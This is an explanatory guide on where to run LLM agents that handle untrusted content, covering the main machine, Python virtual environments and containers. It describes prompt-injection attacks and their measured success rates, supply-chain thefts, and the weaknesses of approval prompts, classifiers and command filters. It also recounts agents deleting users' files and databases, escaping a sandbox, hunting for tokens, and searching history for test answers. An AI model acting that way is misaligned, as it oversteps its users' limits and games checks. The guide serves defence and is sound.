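# Running LLM agents on untrusted content: main machine, Python virtual environment or container

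## How untrusted content becomes an action on a computer

An LLM agent is a large language model that can call tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools let it run commands, read and write files, and send requests over the network. Developers use agents to install, test and change software, and other people use them to search the web or work through large numbers of documents. Much of what an agent takes in is *untrusted content*, meaning anything it reads or runs that neither its user nor its operator wrote or checked, such as a web page, a stranger's code repository or a package from a public index. Such content can lead an agent to delete files, copy out passwords or plant faulty code when its user asked for none of this. The extent of the damage depends largely on where the agent runs, which is usually a person's main machine (the computer and user account they use for daily work,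 with their files, keys and logged-in sessions), a Python virtual environment on that machine, or a container.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer has copied a repository from the web and asks an agent to install the project and run its tests. The language model usually runs on a provider's servers and only takes in and returns text. An ordinary program called the *harness* runs on the developer's computer, sends text to the model and acts on the replies.

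The harness first sends the model the developer's request, the operator's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a *tool call*, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call is to read the README, the file in which a project's authors explain how to install it. The harness reads the file from disk, appends its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

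The model's input now contains a stranger's text alongside the developer's. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an article on a report by the software-security body OWASP, traces prompt injection to this mixing. A language model processes the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream of tokens (word fragments), and no one has a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

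The README contains a command that installs the packages the project needs, and the model returns a tool call containing that command. This output is only text, so it has not yet changed anything on the computer. The harness may check the command against its rules or ask the developer for approval. It then starts a process (a running program) to execute the command. That process typically starts others. For example, a shell starts the package installer, which may run scripts that came with the packages.

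The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, carries out every file, network and process request that programs make. Each process runs under a user account, normally the account of the process that started it. The developer launched the harness, so it runs under the developer's account, and so do the shell, the installer and the install scripts.

When one of these processes tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's account with the file's owner and permissions. For example, the permissions on a private key that the developer uses to log in to a server usually let the owner read and write it and give other ordinary accounts no access. A colleague with a separate account on the same computer can't read the key, but an install script from a stranger's package can, because it runs under the developer's account. On a typical desktop system, any account may also open an outgoing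 network connection to any address.

For this check, the kernel uses the process, its account, the operation and the operation's target. It has no record of the README, the model's reply or what the developer wanted, so it treats a command the same way whether the developer typed it or the model issued it because of a stranger's text. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes coding agents as running "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user".

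The harness has the conversation and can inspect a tool call before it runs. But NVIDIA points out that once control passes to a subprocess, the application can no longer see or control it, and that attackers often use a permitted tool to call a restricted one. The kernel controls the subprocess but never receives the conversation, so neither the harness nor the kernel can supply the missing check at that point.

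### Injection, malicious code and honest mistakes

*Prompt injection* happens when a model follows text in untrusted content as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes into the prompt itself, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in outside material that the agent will process. Indirect injection is the main worry for someone who points an agent at web pages and repositories, and malware scanners offer little help against it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but still loads a poisoned README, containing only prose, into the model's context.

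Malicious code in a package or repository can do harm even if the model resists every prompt injection, because the model may install exactly the package the developer named and the harm then comes from the package's own code. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models, stayed on the Python package index PyPI for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. A package's clean history is also weak evidence that its next version is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that supplied tools to agents, released fifteen harmless versions before adding a single line that sent data out.

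A single download can contain both malicious code and instructions planted for the agent, and each requires different precautions. Anthropic notes that conventional dependency auditing (fixing the version, verifying signatures, reviewing the source) addresses the code but misses the planted instructions. Training a model to ignore those instructions doesn't stop a malicious install script from running.

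An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on confining agents on developers' machines, lists an unintended recursive deletion alongside the theft of a login key. Chhabra and colleagues describe how a badly worded request can accidentally override an operator's rules, and how a model's behaviour can drift over a long conversation. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models misread situations and make obvious errors less often, but they are better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Its Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

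These causes matter less when setting up a run than when cleaning up after one, because each leads to a process under some account making a request that the kernel grants or refuses. If the process cannot read the developer's cloud password anywhere, then a planted instruction, a hostile package or a model's own mistake cannot leak it. The useful question before a run is therefore what the process can read, change and contact, and one can answer it without predicting which failure will occur.

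### How often injected instructions succeed

If models always ignored planted instructions, that part of the problem would disappear. They have improved a lot but still fall short, and researchers have measured by how much.

The largest study of 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues), reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless task and let the attacker fill in one piece of outside material, such as an e-mail, a comment in a code file or part of a web page. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. Of the 271,588 attempts left after the researchers removed duplicates, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against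 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts against coding agents, 3.13% against agents that operate a graphical interface, and 4.82% against agents with other tools.

The attackers could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, which made their task easier than that of most real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, and all of the models date from 2025. But the headline rates count an attack only if the agent also concealed it, so they are too low for judging containment. A stolen key does harm even if the agent reports the theft. Counting attacks with or without concealment, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its headline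 rate. For more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the figure was 1% to 3%.

Newer models do better. The security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The figures that Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces give the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts:

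| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The comparison comes from the maker of the winning model, but the test comes from Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the competition. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* puts the previous Opus model at 5.5% on the same test and adds that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That result is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if those scenarios were a random draw from everything attackers try, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and its *System Card* (2026) says the model performed about as well as Opus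 5 or better on every injection test the company reports.

The setting can matter as much as the model, so a rate measured in one set-up is a poor guide to another. VentureBeat, citing an earlier system card from February 2026, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt got through 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

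Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a single-attempt rate of 3.1%, the formula gives about 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate is 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.7, on another Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, where the formula gives 9.5%. The measured rates are probably lower because attacks nearly always fail in some cases and succeed quickly in others.

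That unevenness also helps attackers, because someone who publishes a poisoned page can test many attacks and keep the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model did so again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 attacks in the selection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the study, worked on each of the other models at rates between 44% and 81%. For a page that many agents will read, these figures are more relevant than an average over everything the contestants tried.

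Resistance to planted text also gives little protection when the user passes the instructions on. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by e-mail to paste a prompt into a coding agent. The prompt read like routine set-up instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent received this as a message from its user, and it complied in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

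Schneier considers prevention "impossible in the general case" but grants that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases. The evidence fits that judgement. A resistant model is worth choosing because it makes misled runs rarer, but an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low failure rate can leave some runs misled. The safeguards that limit damage therefore have to work even after the model has been misled.

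### Boundary and reach

Two terms are useful for comparing places to run an agent. A *boundary* is a limit that something outside a process enforces on it. *Reach* is everything a run can read, change or contact.

Under this definition, an operator's instruction not to read keys is not a boundary, because it works only as long as the model follows it. A harness rule against certain commands controls which processes start, but does not limit what a permitted process does next. File permissions are a good boundary between accounts, but on the main machine the agent's processes run under the same account that owns the developer's private files, so permissions do not separate the two.

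A boundary limits the damage a run can do, but it does not make the run's work trustworthy. An agent that may write to a project folder can still put a backdoor into the project. NVIDIA's guidance does not cover manipulated output of this kind and leaves it to the user to check. Even inside a very tight boundary, an agent can be dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Besides improving safety, a tight boundary is convenient. Anthropic observes that it lets an agent run without a person approving each action.

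The three settings differ in how much they restrict what the agent's processes can reach. An agent that runs directly on the main machine can reach whatever the user's account can, including files, keys and logged-in sessions. A Python virtual environment is a directory with its own link to a Python interpreter and its own installed packages. It changes which packages a Python program finds but does not restrict what the process can reach. A container is a group of processes that share the operating system's kernel but have a separate file system, process list and network. Processes in the container cannot reach the user's files unless someone makes those files visible inside it or a flaw in the kernel lets a process out.

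## Running the agent on your main machine

Anyone who installs a coding agent and starts it in a terminal is running it on their main machine, where the kernel gives its processes the same permissions as that person. What the agent can access therefore depends on what has accumulated on the computer over the years, which for a developer is usually more than they could list from memory.

### What the account can reach

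The inventory has four headings: what a run can read, what it can change, what it can contact, and what it can leave behind to take effect later.

*Reading* covers every document, photograph and source file in the person's home directory, the folder that holds their account's files. The most useful files to a thief are small text files containing credentials. Keys for logging in to remote computers over SSH and credentials for Amazon's cloud are each in a folder with a standard name. Developers also keep API tokens, which programs use instead of passwords to access online services, in files named `.env`. NVIDIA points out that these files are often inside the project folder, so an agent can find them without leaving its workspace.

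Other tokens are stored in environment variables, named values that a process normally passes to the processes it starts. If a developer's terminal has a cloud key in such a variable, the harness inherits it, and so does every command the agent runs unless the harness removes it. The browser profile folder also holds credentials, including saved passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in to websites, along with the browsing history. Browsers usually encrypt the passwords and cookies, but the decryption key often belongs to the same user account, so protection from that account's own processes varies between systems. macOS asks for permission before a program first opens folders such as Documents, but it attributes a command to the terminal application that launched it, so one approval usually covers everything that runs there afterwards.

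An agent may search for credentials even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

The agent can change or delete nearly everything the account owns, including backups on an attached drive and folders that a sync service mirrors to the cloud. Files it deletes with a shell command usually skip the Trash. Without administrator rights, it can't replace the operating system's own files, but those can be reinstalled, unlike personal files such as photographs.

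An agent on your main machine can *contact* the whole internet and the local network, where it may be able to reach the router's settings page, a shared storage drive and other people's computers. It can also reach services that accept connections only from the computer itself, such as a test database, which developers often leave without a password because they expect no one else to connect. If it can use the developer's logged-in GitHub client or database password, it can change things on other computers. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases, in which agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction and attempted structural changes to a production database, which serves real users.

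*Persisting* means leaving something that takes effect after the run has ended. A shell start-up file such as `.zshrc` runs every time the user opens a terminal. NVIDIA also lists configuration files, where an altered address could redirect data, and the personal program folder, where a doctored copy of Python could take the place of the real one. Many agent harnesses also load memory and instruction files at the start of each session. According to Anthropic, an injection in one of these files returns every time the agent starts.

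### A theft and a deletion

On 26 August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, that the packages stayed available for four hours. When installed, they scanned the developer's computer for sensitive data and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories.

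GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of those repositories. About half still worked when it checked. Two days after the release, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. GitGuardian thinks this second wave very likely went through GitHub's interface alone, in which case only revoking the tokens, not cleaning the infected computers, would have stopped it.

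A single install used all four kinds of reach. It read credentials, contacted GitHub, led to changes in private repositories and, according to outside research that GitGuardian cites, left a shutdown command in shell start-up files. An agent that installs packages on request exposes its user to the same risk. The malware also tried to use AI tools already on the victims' computers to search for secrets. It tried this on 366 systems, and 95 produced the requested file. GitGuardian attributes many of the missing files to refusals. Some tools did refuse explicitly, but a file could also be missing because a tool failed to run.

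The accidental case dates from 10 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task. He stopped the process after it had done much of the damage. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that he acknowledged using full-access mode, in which the agent runs directly on the computer. The article also reports that a developer, Bruno Lemos, said the model had damaged a live production database.

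OpenAI confirmed the problem in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The company's Thibault Sottiaux wrote of "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions, most commonly with full access on and no sandbox, and attributed them to an "honest mistake" by the model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI considers such deletions extremely rare and says they should not happen even with full access.

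A handful of reports can't give a failure rate without a count of the runs that went well, but they show that one mistake can delete most of a person's files when nothing outside the agent limits it. The problem affects more than one company's models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss with a Claude agent. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, recovered most of his data from version control and session logs, but he had no daily backup.

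### Approval prompts

Most people who run an agent this way rely on approval prompts. The harness shows the proposed command and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with this defence. It could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic reasoned that its average user was a developer who could read a shell command and judge the risk.

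The company's telemetry later showed that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. NVIDIA warns of the same problem.

The 93% figure does not by itself prove inattention, because most of a coding agent's requests are routine and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Suppose that 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A reviewer who reads every command and refuses those 2, along with 68 that are clumsy or unwanted, approves 93%. Someone who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but has only a 7% chance of stopping any given harmful one. The approval rate can't distinguish these two reviewers because it doesn't show which requests deserved refusal. It does show that users approve about thirteen requests for every one they refuse, and it is hard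 to stay alert under those conditions. The case for fatigue is based on Anthropic's wider experience with its users, and I know of no reason to doubt it.

Experienced users seem to give up on checking each step. Anthropic found that they let the agent proceed without asking roughly twice as often as new users do, but also interrupt it more often while it works. Watching the agent this way works when it drifts slowly off its task, but is a poor defence against a fast, irreversible action. Shumer and Guillemot both intervened and still lost files, and a process can send off a key before anyone reads the line on the screen.

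Even an attentive reviewer approves only a description of an action, and the agent may do something different. In *The Indian Express* article "I nearly had a heart attack", the investor Nick Davidov says that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked to delete temporary Office files from his wife's computer. He agreed, and the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, which he was later able to start retrieving from Apple's cloud storage. Test runs are hard to review for the same reason, because a two-word command may run code from hundreds of files.

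Prompts can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

One response to fatigue is to have a second model approve actions. Anthropic's auto mode passes riskier actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses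 that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

Anthropic recommends auto mode over running with no checks, but warns against using it to replace careful human review on important systems. This advice seems right. A classifier doesn't get tired, but like a person, it judges actions before they run and doesn't limit what the process can access. Anthropic also added a sandbox to Claude Code, which does limit access and cut permission prompts by 84%.

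### Command filters

A command filter compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns before the harness runs it. AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, has a component that runs model-written code directly on the user's computer. According to its reference page, *autogen_ext.code_executors.local*, the component checks command-line code against "a list of dangerous commands".

Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.local* contains no such check. The program prints a warning that recommends the container-based version, then saves the model's code to a file and runs it with a copy of all the environment variables. Open Agent AI Security (2026) also looked for the filter and found none. Someone who relied only on the reference page would therefore think the set-up had a safeguard that it lacks.

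An early version of AutoGen included a filter with five patterns, one of which banned every use of `rm -rf`, the shell command that deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. The filter checked only shell scripts, so Python code that did the same deletion passed. AG2, a separate project that descends from the same code, still has a filter, which it presents as a "baseline level of protection" for people who run code without a container.

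The default list in AG2's *ShellExecutor*, a tool for running shell commands, has 20 patterns. They cover deleting system folders or the home directory, overwriting or formatting disks, and running a command that copies itself until the computer stalls. None covers reading a key, sending a file to a stranger or editing a shell start-up file. Of the four headings above, the list addresses only part of one, what a run can change.

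Dangerous deletions alone are hard to filter out. A ban on every `rm -rf` stops an agent from clearing its own temporary build folder, which is ordinary work. AG2's narrower patterns allow that, but they recognise the home directory only when the command uses the shell's abbreviation for it. The command that the AI Incident Database gives for Shumer's loss used the folder's full path, and it matches none of the 20 patterns. AG2 offers a separate check on file paths that might have caught it, but that check also runs before the command starts, and the tool then launches an ordinary shell with all the account's permissions.

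Adding more patterns would not solve this, because a general-purpose language has unlimited ways to express the same action. A Python program can delete files with a library function instead of a shell command. It can also assemble a command from fragments at runtime, so the forbidden text never appears in the code the filter checks.

A cleverer filter that analysed the program could not be right in every case. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether running it would delete a certain file. If we add a final line that deletes the file to a program that only calculates, the new program deletes the file exactly when the original calculation finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. A checker could instead reject every program it cannot clear, but it would then reject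 a good deal of harmless code, which would hinder a coding agent, whose job is to write and run code.

Lists of permitted commands work better, as long as no command on them can run arbitrary code. An agent allowed to run `python` with any arguments can do anything Python can do. When a user switches on auto mode, Anthropic suspends blanket permissions for shells, language interpreters and the scripts that package managers run. It admits that its list of risky permissions is bound to be incomplete.

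A filter is worth having against familiar accidents because it takes almost no effort to add. But people shouldn't treat it as a security boundary when deciding which files can be on the same machine as the agent.

### When the main machine is good enough

Running the agent on the main machine needs no set-up, and the agent can use the compilers, databases and logged-in tools that the developer already has. Anthropic argues that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, a shell and the network. It also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. A developer who spends an hour repairing a sandbox for a five-minute job will probably switch it off next time.

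Some work gains little from the extra protection. A language model without tools can give bad advice about a web page that someone pastes into it, but it cannot act on the computer. Running an agent on the main machine is also reasonable when it works only on text or code that its user wrote, because no stranger has had a chance to plant anything there. That condition is easy to break without noticing, because the agent takes in untrusted content as soon as it installs a package or looks up an error message on the web.

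An agent can make mistakes even with trusted material, so if you run it on your main machine, you need a backup that its account can't alter, such as a drive that stays unplugged between backups. A backup can restore deleted files, but it can't prevent theft. To reduce that risk, Strumpflohner advises developers to keep tokens out of plain-text configuration files and regularly check what sensitive data their computers hold.

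### Separate accounts and spare computers

Two fairly simple ways to reduce what the agent can access are to run it under a second user account on the same computer or to use a different computer that holds no personal data.

| | The person's own account | Separate account without administrator rights | Spare computer without personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | All the person's files and many of their credentials | The agent's files, and any files open to all accounts | Whatever someone has put on that computer |
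| Changing | Nearly all the person's files | The agent's files, and any shared folders it may write to | Everything on that computer |
| Contacting | Internet, local network, services on the computer, logged-in tools | Internet, local network and services on the computer | Internet and, unless someone separates it, the local network |
| Persisting | Start-up files that run in the person's next session | Start-up files and scheduled jobs of the agent's account | Anything, until someone wipes the computer |

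A separate account uses the file permissions that the kernel already enforces between users. As one layer of protection, NVIDIA recommends running coding tools and everything they launch as their own user where possible. In *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one participant argued that an agent with its own account could damage only its own home directory. Others replied that it could still read any file open to all accounts, and could write to some of them. Some systems make home directories readable by other users by default, which exposes more files to the agent.

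A second user account helps only if it starts out empty. It shouldn't have administrator rights, and the person should start a new login session for it, because switching accounts inside an existing terminal can carry over environment variables, including tokens. If the agent needs a credential, it should have its own, which gives access only to what the task requires. The second account doesn't change network access, so the agent can still send out anything it can read and connect to an unprotected database on the same computer.

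A spare computer keeps personal files out of the agent's reach, and its owner can wipe it after a bad run. If the owner signs in to their usual browser or cloud drive, though, synchronisation may copy passwords and documents onto it. The computer can also still contact other machines on a home or office network, unless it uses a guest network isolated from them. A rented server avoids this problem because it is not on the local network.

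## Why a Python virtual environment does not contain an agent

A Python virtual environment separates only Python packages, so an agent started inside it is not cut off from the rest of the machine. The environment's name, and the word "isolated" in its documentation, can suggest otherwise. Python developers usually create a virtual environment for each project, and set-up guides for agent software often begin with one. Creating it takes seconds and needs neither a second account nor a spare computer.

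### What the venv module creates

Programs that use the same Python installation normally share one set of third-party packages, so if two projects need different versions of a library, one of them breaks. Developers had long solved this with separate tools when *PEP 405* (Meyer, 2011), a Python Enhancement Proposal, argued for building the solution into Python itself. Meyer lists the uses of virtual environments as managing dependencies, installing packages without administrator access, and testing software on several Python versions.

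The command `python3 -m venv .venv` creates a directory called `.venv`. Debian's *venv.rst*, a copy of the official documentation for Python 3.14, describes the contents:

- `pyvenv.cfg` is a short text file. Its `home` line gives the location of the *base* Python, the installation from which someone ran the command.
- `bin` (`Scripts` on Windows) holds a copy of the interpreter or a symbolic link to it, which is a file that points to another file.
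- `site-packages` is the folder for third-party packages. At first it normally contains only pip, the package installer.

When the interpreter starts, it looks for `pyvenv.cfg` in its own directory and in the one above. If it was started through a link, it searches from the link's location. If it finds the file with a `home` line, it sets `sys.base_prefix` to the base installation and `sys.prefix` to the environment's directory. It finds the standard library, the modules that come with Python, in the base installation and looks for third-party packages in the environment's directory. Outside a virtual environment the two values are equal, so comparing them shows whether an interpreter is running in one.

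*Activation* is a convenience for people who type commands. A script puts the environment's `bin` directory at the front of `PATH`, the list of directories that a shell searches in order for a program, so `python3` then runs the environment's interpreter. The script also records the environment's location in a variable and usually adds the environment's name to the shell prompt. A developer can use the same packages without activation by calling the interpreter by its full path.

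Activating a virtual environment affects only the current shell and the processes it starts. According to AG2's documentation, AutoGen's command-line executors run each block of code in a new process. If an agent activates an environment in one block, the environment is no longer active in the next, and a package the agent installs there may end up in the base Python.

Suppose Python 3.14 is installed in `/usr/local`, and a developer with the account `ada` has a virtual environment in her project folder. The table shows what changes when she activates the environment.

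| | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|
| File that `python3` starts | `/usr/local/bin/python3` | `/home/ada/project/.venv/bin/python3`, a link to the same interpreter |
| `sys.prefix` | `/usr/local` | `/home/ada/project/.venv` |
| `sys.base_prefix` | `/usr/local` | `/usr/local` |
| Third-party packages | Those of the base Python | Those in `.venv` |
| Standard library | That of the base Python | That of the base Python |
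| User account | `ada` | `ada` |
| Home directory | `/home/ada` | `/home/ada` |
| Network | Whatever `ada` can contact | Whatever `ada` can contact |

Nothing outside the process enforces even the package separation. The interpreter sets its own search path from a settings file. Ada's account owns that file, so any program she runs can edit it, and changing one line from `false` to `true` makes the base packages available again. A running program can also add any folder to its search path. venv is meant to stop well-behaved projects from interfering with each other, and those projects leave the settings alone, so the lack of enforcement is not a defect.

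### Two harmless actions, step by step

With the environment active, Ada's agent runs a short Python program that creates an empty file, `note.txt`, in her home directory. The shell searches `PATH`, finds the link in `.venv/bin` first and passes it to the kernel to start. The kernel follows the link to the base interpreter and starts that under Ada's account.

The interpreter then reads `pyvenv.cfg` and sets its package folders. The program gets the home directory from the environment variable `HOME`, which activation doesn't change, and makes a system call to create `/home/ada/note.txt`. The kernel checks that Ada's account may pass through each directory in that path and write to the last one. She owns her home directory, so the kernel creates the file.

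The kernel therefore allows or refuses the request based on the ordinary file-permission check, here on the directory. The check depends on which account makes the request, here `ada`, an approach that old design notes by Python developers on securing the interpreter call "who-I-am security". Without the virtual environment, the shell would have found `/usr/local/bin/python3` directly and the interpreter would have found no settings file, but the kernel would have received the same request from the same account and made the same decision.

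Suppose the agent runs a program that uses `urllib` to open an HTTPS connection to `example.com`. `urllib` is part of the standard library, so the code is the same with or without the virtual environment. The operating system translates the name into a numerical address, and the program then makes a system call to connect to port 443, the usual port for HTTPS, at that address. The kernel looks up a route and applies any firewall rules, which can depend on the address, the port and, on some systems, the account. A typical desktop computer has no rule against outgoing connections, so this one goes through.

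Once the connection is open, Python verifies the server's certificate to make sure that the server really is `example.com`. A virtual environment can influence this step, because programs that use the `requests` library normally take their list of trusted certificate issuers from an installed package. That list affects which servers the program accepts as genuine, but it doesn't limit where the program can send data, since a thief's server can have a valid certificate.

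The kernel's checks stay the same, with one small exception. Some firewalls and security modules identify a program by the path of its executable file, so they may treat a copied interpreter differently from the original. Any restriction then comes from the firewall or security module's rule rather than from the virtual environment, and that rule may just as easily exempt the copy as restrict it.

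### Shell commands and package installation

Agents also run many programs unrelated to Python, such as `git`, `curl` and `rm`, which never read `pyvenv.cfg`. Activation affects them only through `PATH`, and since the environment's `bin` directory has no program called `rm`, the shell finds the usual one in a later directory. An active environment would not have changed either of the two cases from the main machine, because Shumer lost his files to a shell command and the malicious Nx packages were JavaScript.

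A developer can give AutoGen's local executor a virtual environment, but this covers little of what the executor can run. According to Microsoft, it accepts Bash and PowerShell scripts as well as Python. Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor* describes the local version as running all commands on the host machine. A Python program in the environment can also start other programs, including the base interpreter or another project's interpreter.

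Installing a package may run code from it before anyone imports it. pip prefers to download a *wheel*, a ready-built archive that it can unpack without running any of the code inside. If no wheel suits the computer, pip falls back on a *source distribution*, which it must build first. The build can run the package's own code under the account of whoever started pip. Downloading a source distribution without installing it, or doing a trial run, can also start part of the build, because pip may need it to find out which other packages are required.

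pip does this building in what it calls an isolated environment, but that is only a temporary set of packages. The build code can still read Ada's login keys and contact a server. Microsoft's example of the AutoGen executor with a virtual environment consists of a shell command that installs matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. matplotlib is a respectable package, and on common systems pip gets it as a wheel. But if a model has picked up a hostile package's name from a stranger's README, the same line installs that package with the same permissions.

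The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip reject source distributions. This is a sensible default for an agent that chooses packages itself, although some packages can't be installed this way. It mostly delays untrusted code rather than blocking it, because a wheel's code runs as soon as the project imports it. A wheel can even place a file in `site-packages` that makes the interpreter run code each time it starts.

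Deleting the virtual environment afterwards is a convenient way to remove the package, but it cannot retrieve a key the package has already sent away, and it does not remove anything the package wrote elsewhere in the home directory.

### How "isolated" became a security rating

Debian's copy of the official Python documentation describes a virtual environment as, by default, "isolated from the packages in the base environment". AG2's installation guide is less precise, recommending a virtual environment so that AG2's dependencies are "isolated from the rest of your system". This still refers to dependencies, but a hurried reader could think that the environment protects the whole computer. For running code, the guide rightly recommends Docker, the most widely used container software.

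Another AG2 guide puts the two side by side. AG2's *Code Execution* describes a tool that runs model-written Python in a place of the developer's choosing: the system's own Python, a virtual environment or a Docker container. All three are values of the same setting, and the guide rates them on several points, including these:

| Where the code runs | Isolation | Security | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
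| The system's own Python | Minimal | Low | Simple scripts and trusted code |
| A virtual environment | Packages only | Medium | General development |
| A Docker container | Container | Higher | Untrusted code and complex dependencies |

The guide undercuts the "Medium" rating by warning that a virtual environment offers "Package isolation only" and that the code still runs within the user's operating system.

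A hostile program can read every file that Ada can read, whether it runs in the virtual environment or under the system's Python. In both settings, it can also change or delete the same files, contact the same servers and leave the same start-up files behind. If it needs a package that the environment lacks, it can install one or use the standard library, which already covers files, processes and network connections. The virtual environment therefore deserves the same "Low" rating for protection against untrusted code as the system's Python.

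Still, "Medium" isn't completely arbitrary, because a virtual environment has two benefits. If an agent installs an incompatible version of a library in the system's Python, it can break other programs that depend on the library, whereas in a virtual environment it breaks one project. And if a hostile package does nothing until a program imports it, other projects are less likely to set it off, because their interpreters will not normally find it in Ada's `.venv`. But the first benefit is mainly a matter of reliability, and the second disappears once the package runs. Neither prevents a stranger's code from reaching the user's keys.

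AG2 gives sound advice elsewhere. The table recommends Docker for untrusted code, and *PythonCodeExecutionTool*, AG2's reference page for the same tool, warns that running untrusted code in a local environment can be dangerous. But a developer who looks only at the security ratings may settle for the middle option as a reasonable compromise.

The documentation for AutoGen's executors gives a more modest reason for using a virtual environment. By default, the local executor runs code and installs packages in the same Python environment as AutoGen itself. According to AG2, a developer can specify a virtual environment "to prevent polluting the base Python environment". Otherwise, a model that upgrades a shared library could break the harness running it. A notice above this text warns that the local version runs code on the user's own system and calls for caution.

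The table belongs to the older of AG2's two packages, whose guide, *Code Execution*, now carries a notice that the package is in maintenance mode. The newer package's guide, also called *Code Execution*, lists no virtual environment. Developers can have the model's provider run the code, or they can use a tool that runs it in a hosted sandbox, a local Docker container or a backend they write themselves. That tool has no default backend, so forgetting a setting can't cause code to run on the main machine. Its Docker backend has no network access by default, so the HTTPS connection traced above would fail there whatever Python was told to do.

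### What a virtual environment is good for

Virtual environments are still useful. They let projects with conflicting requirements share a computer, and they protect the system's Python from experiments. A developer who keeps a list of the required packages can also delete an environment and rebuild it in a few minutes, which is often the quickest way to recover after an agent has tried several incompatible versions of a library.

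Virtual environments work well alongside a real isolation boundary. *Let agents run code*, a guide from the data-processing company Databricks, has the developer create a virtual environment to manage the libraries of the program that calls the model. The code the model writes, which nobody has checked, runs in an isolated sandbox that the program contacts over a network.

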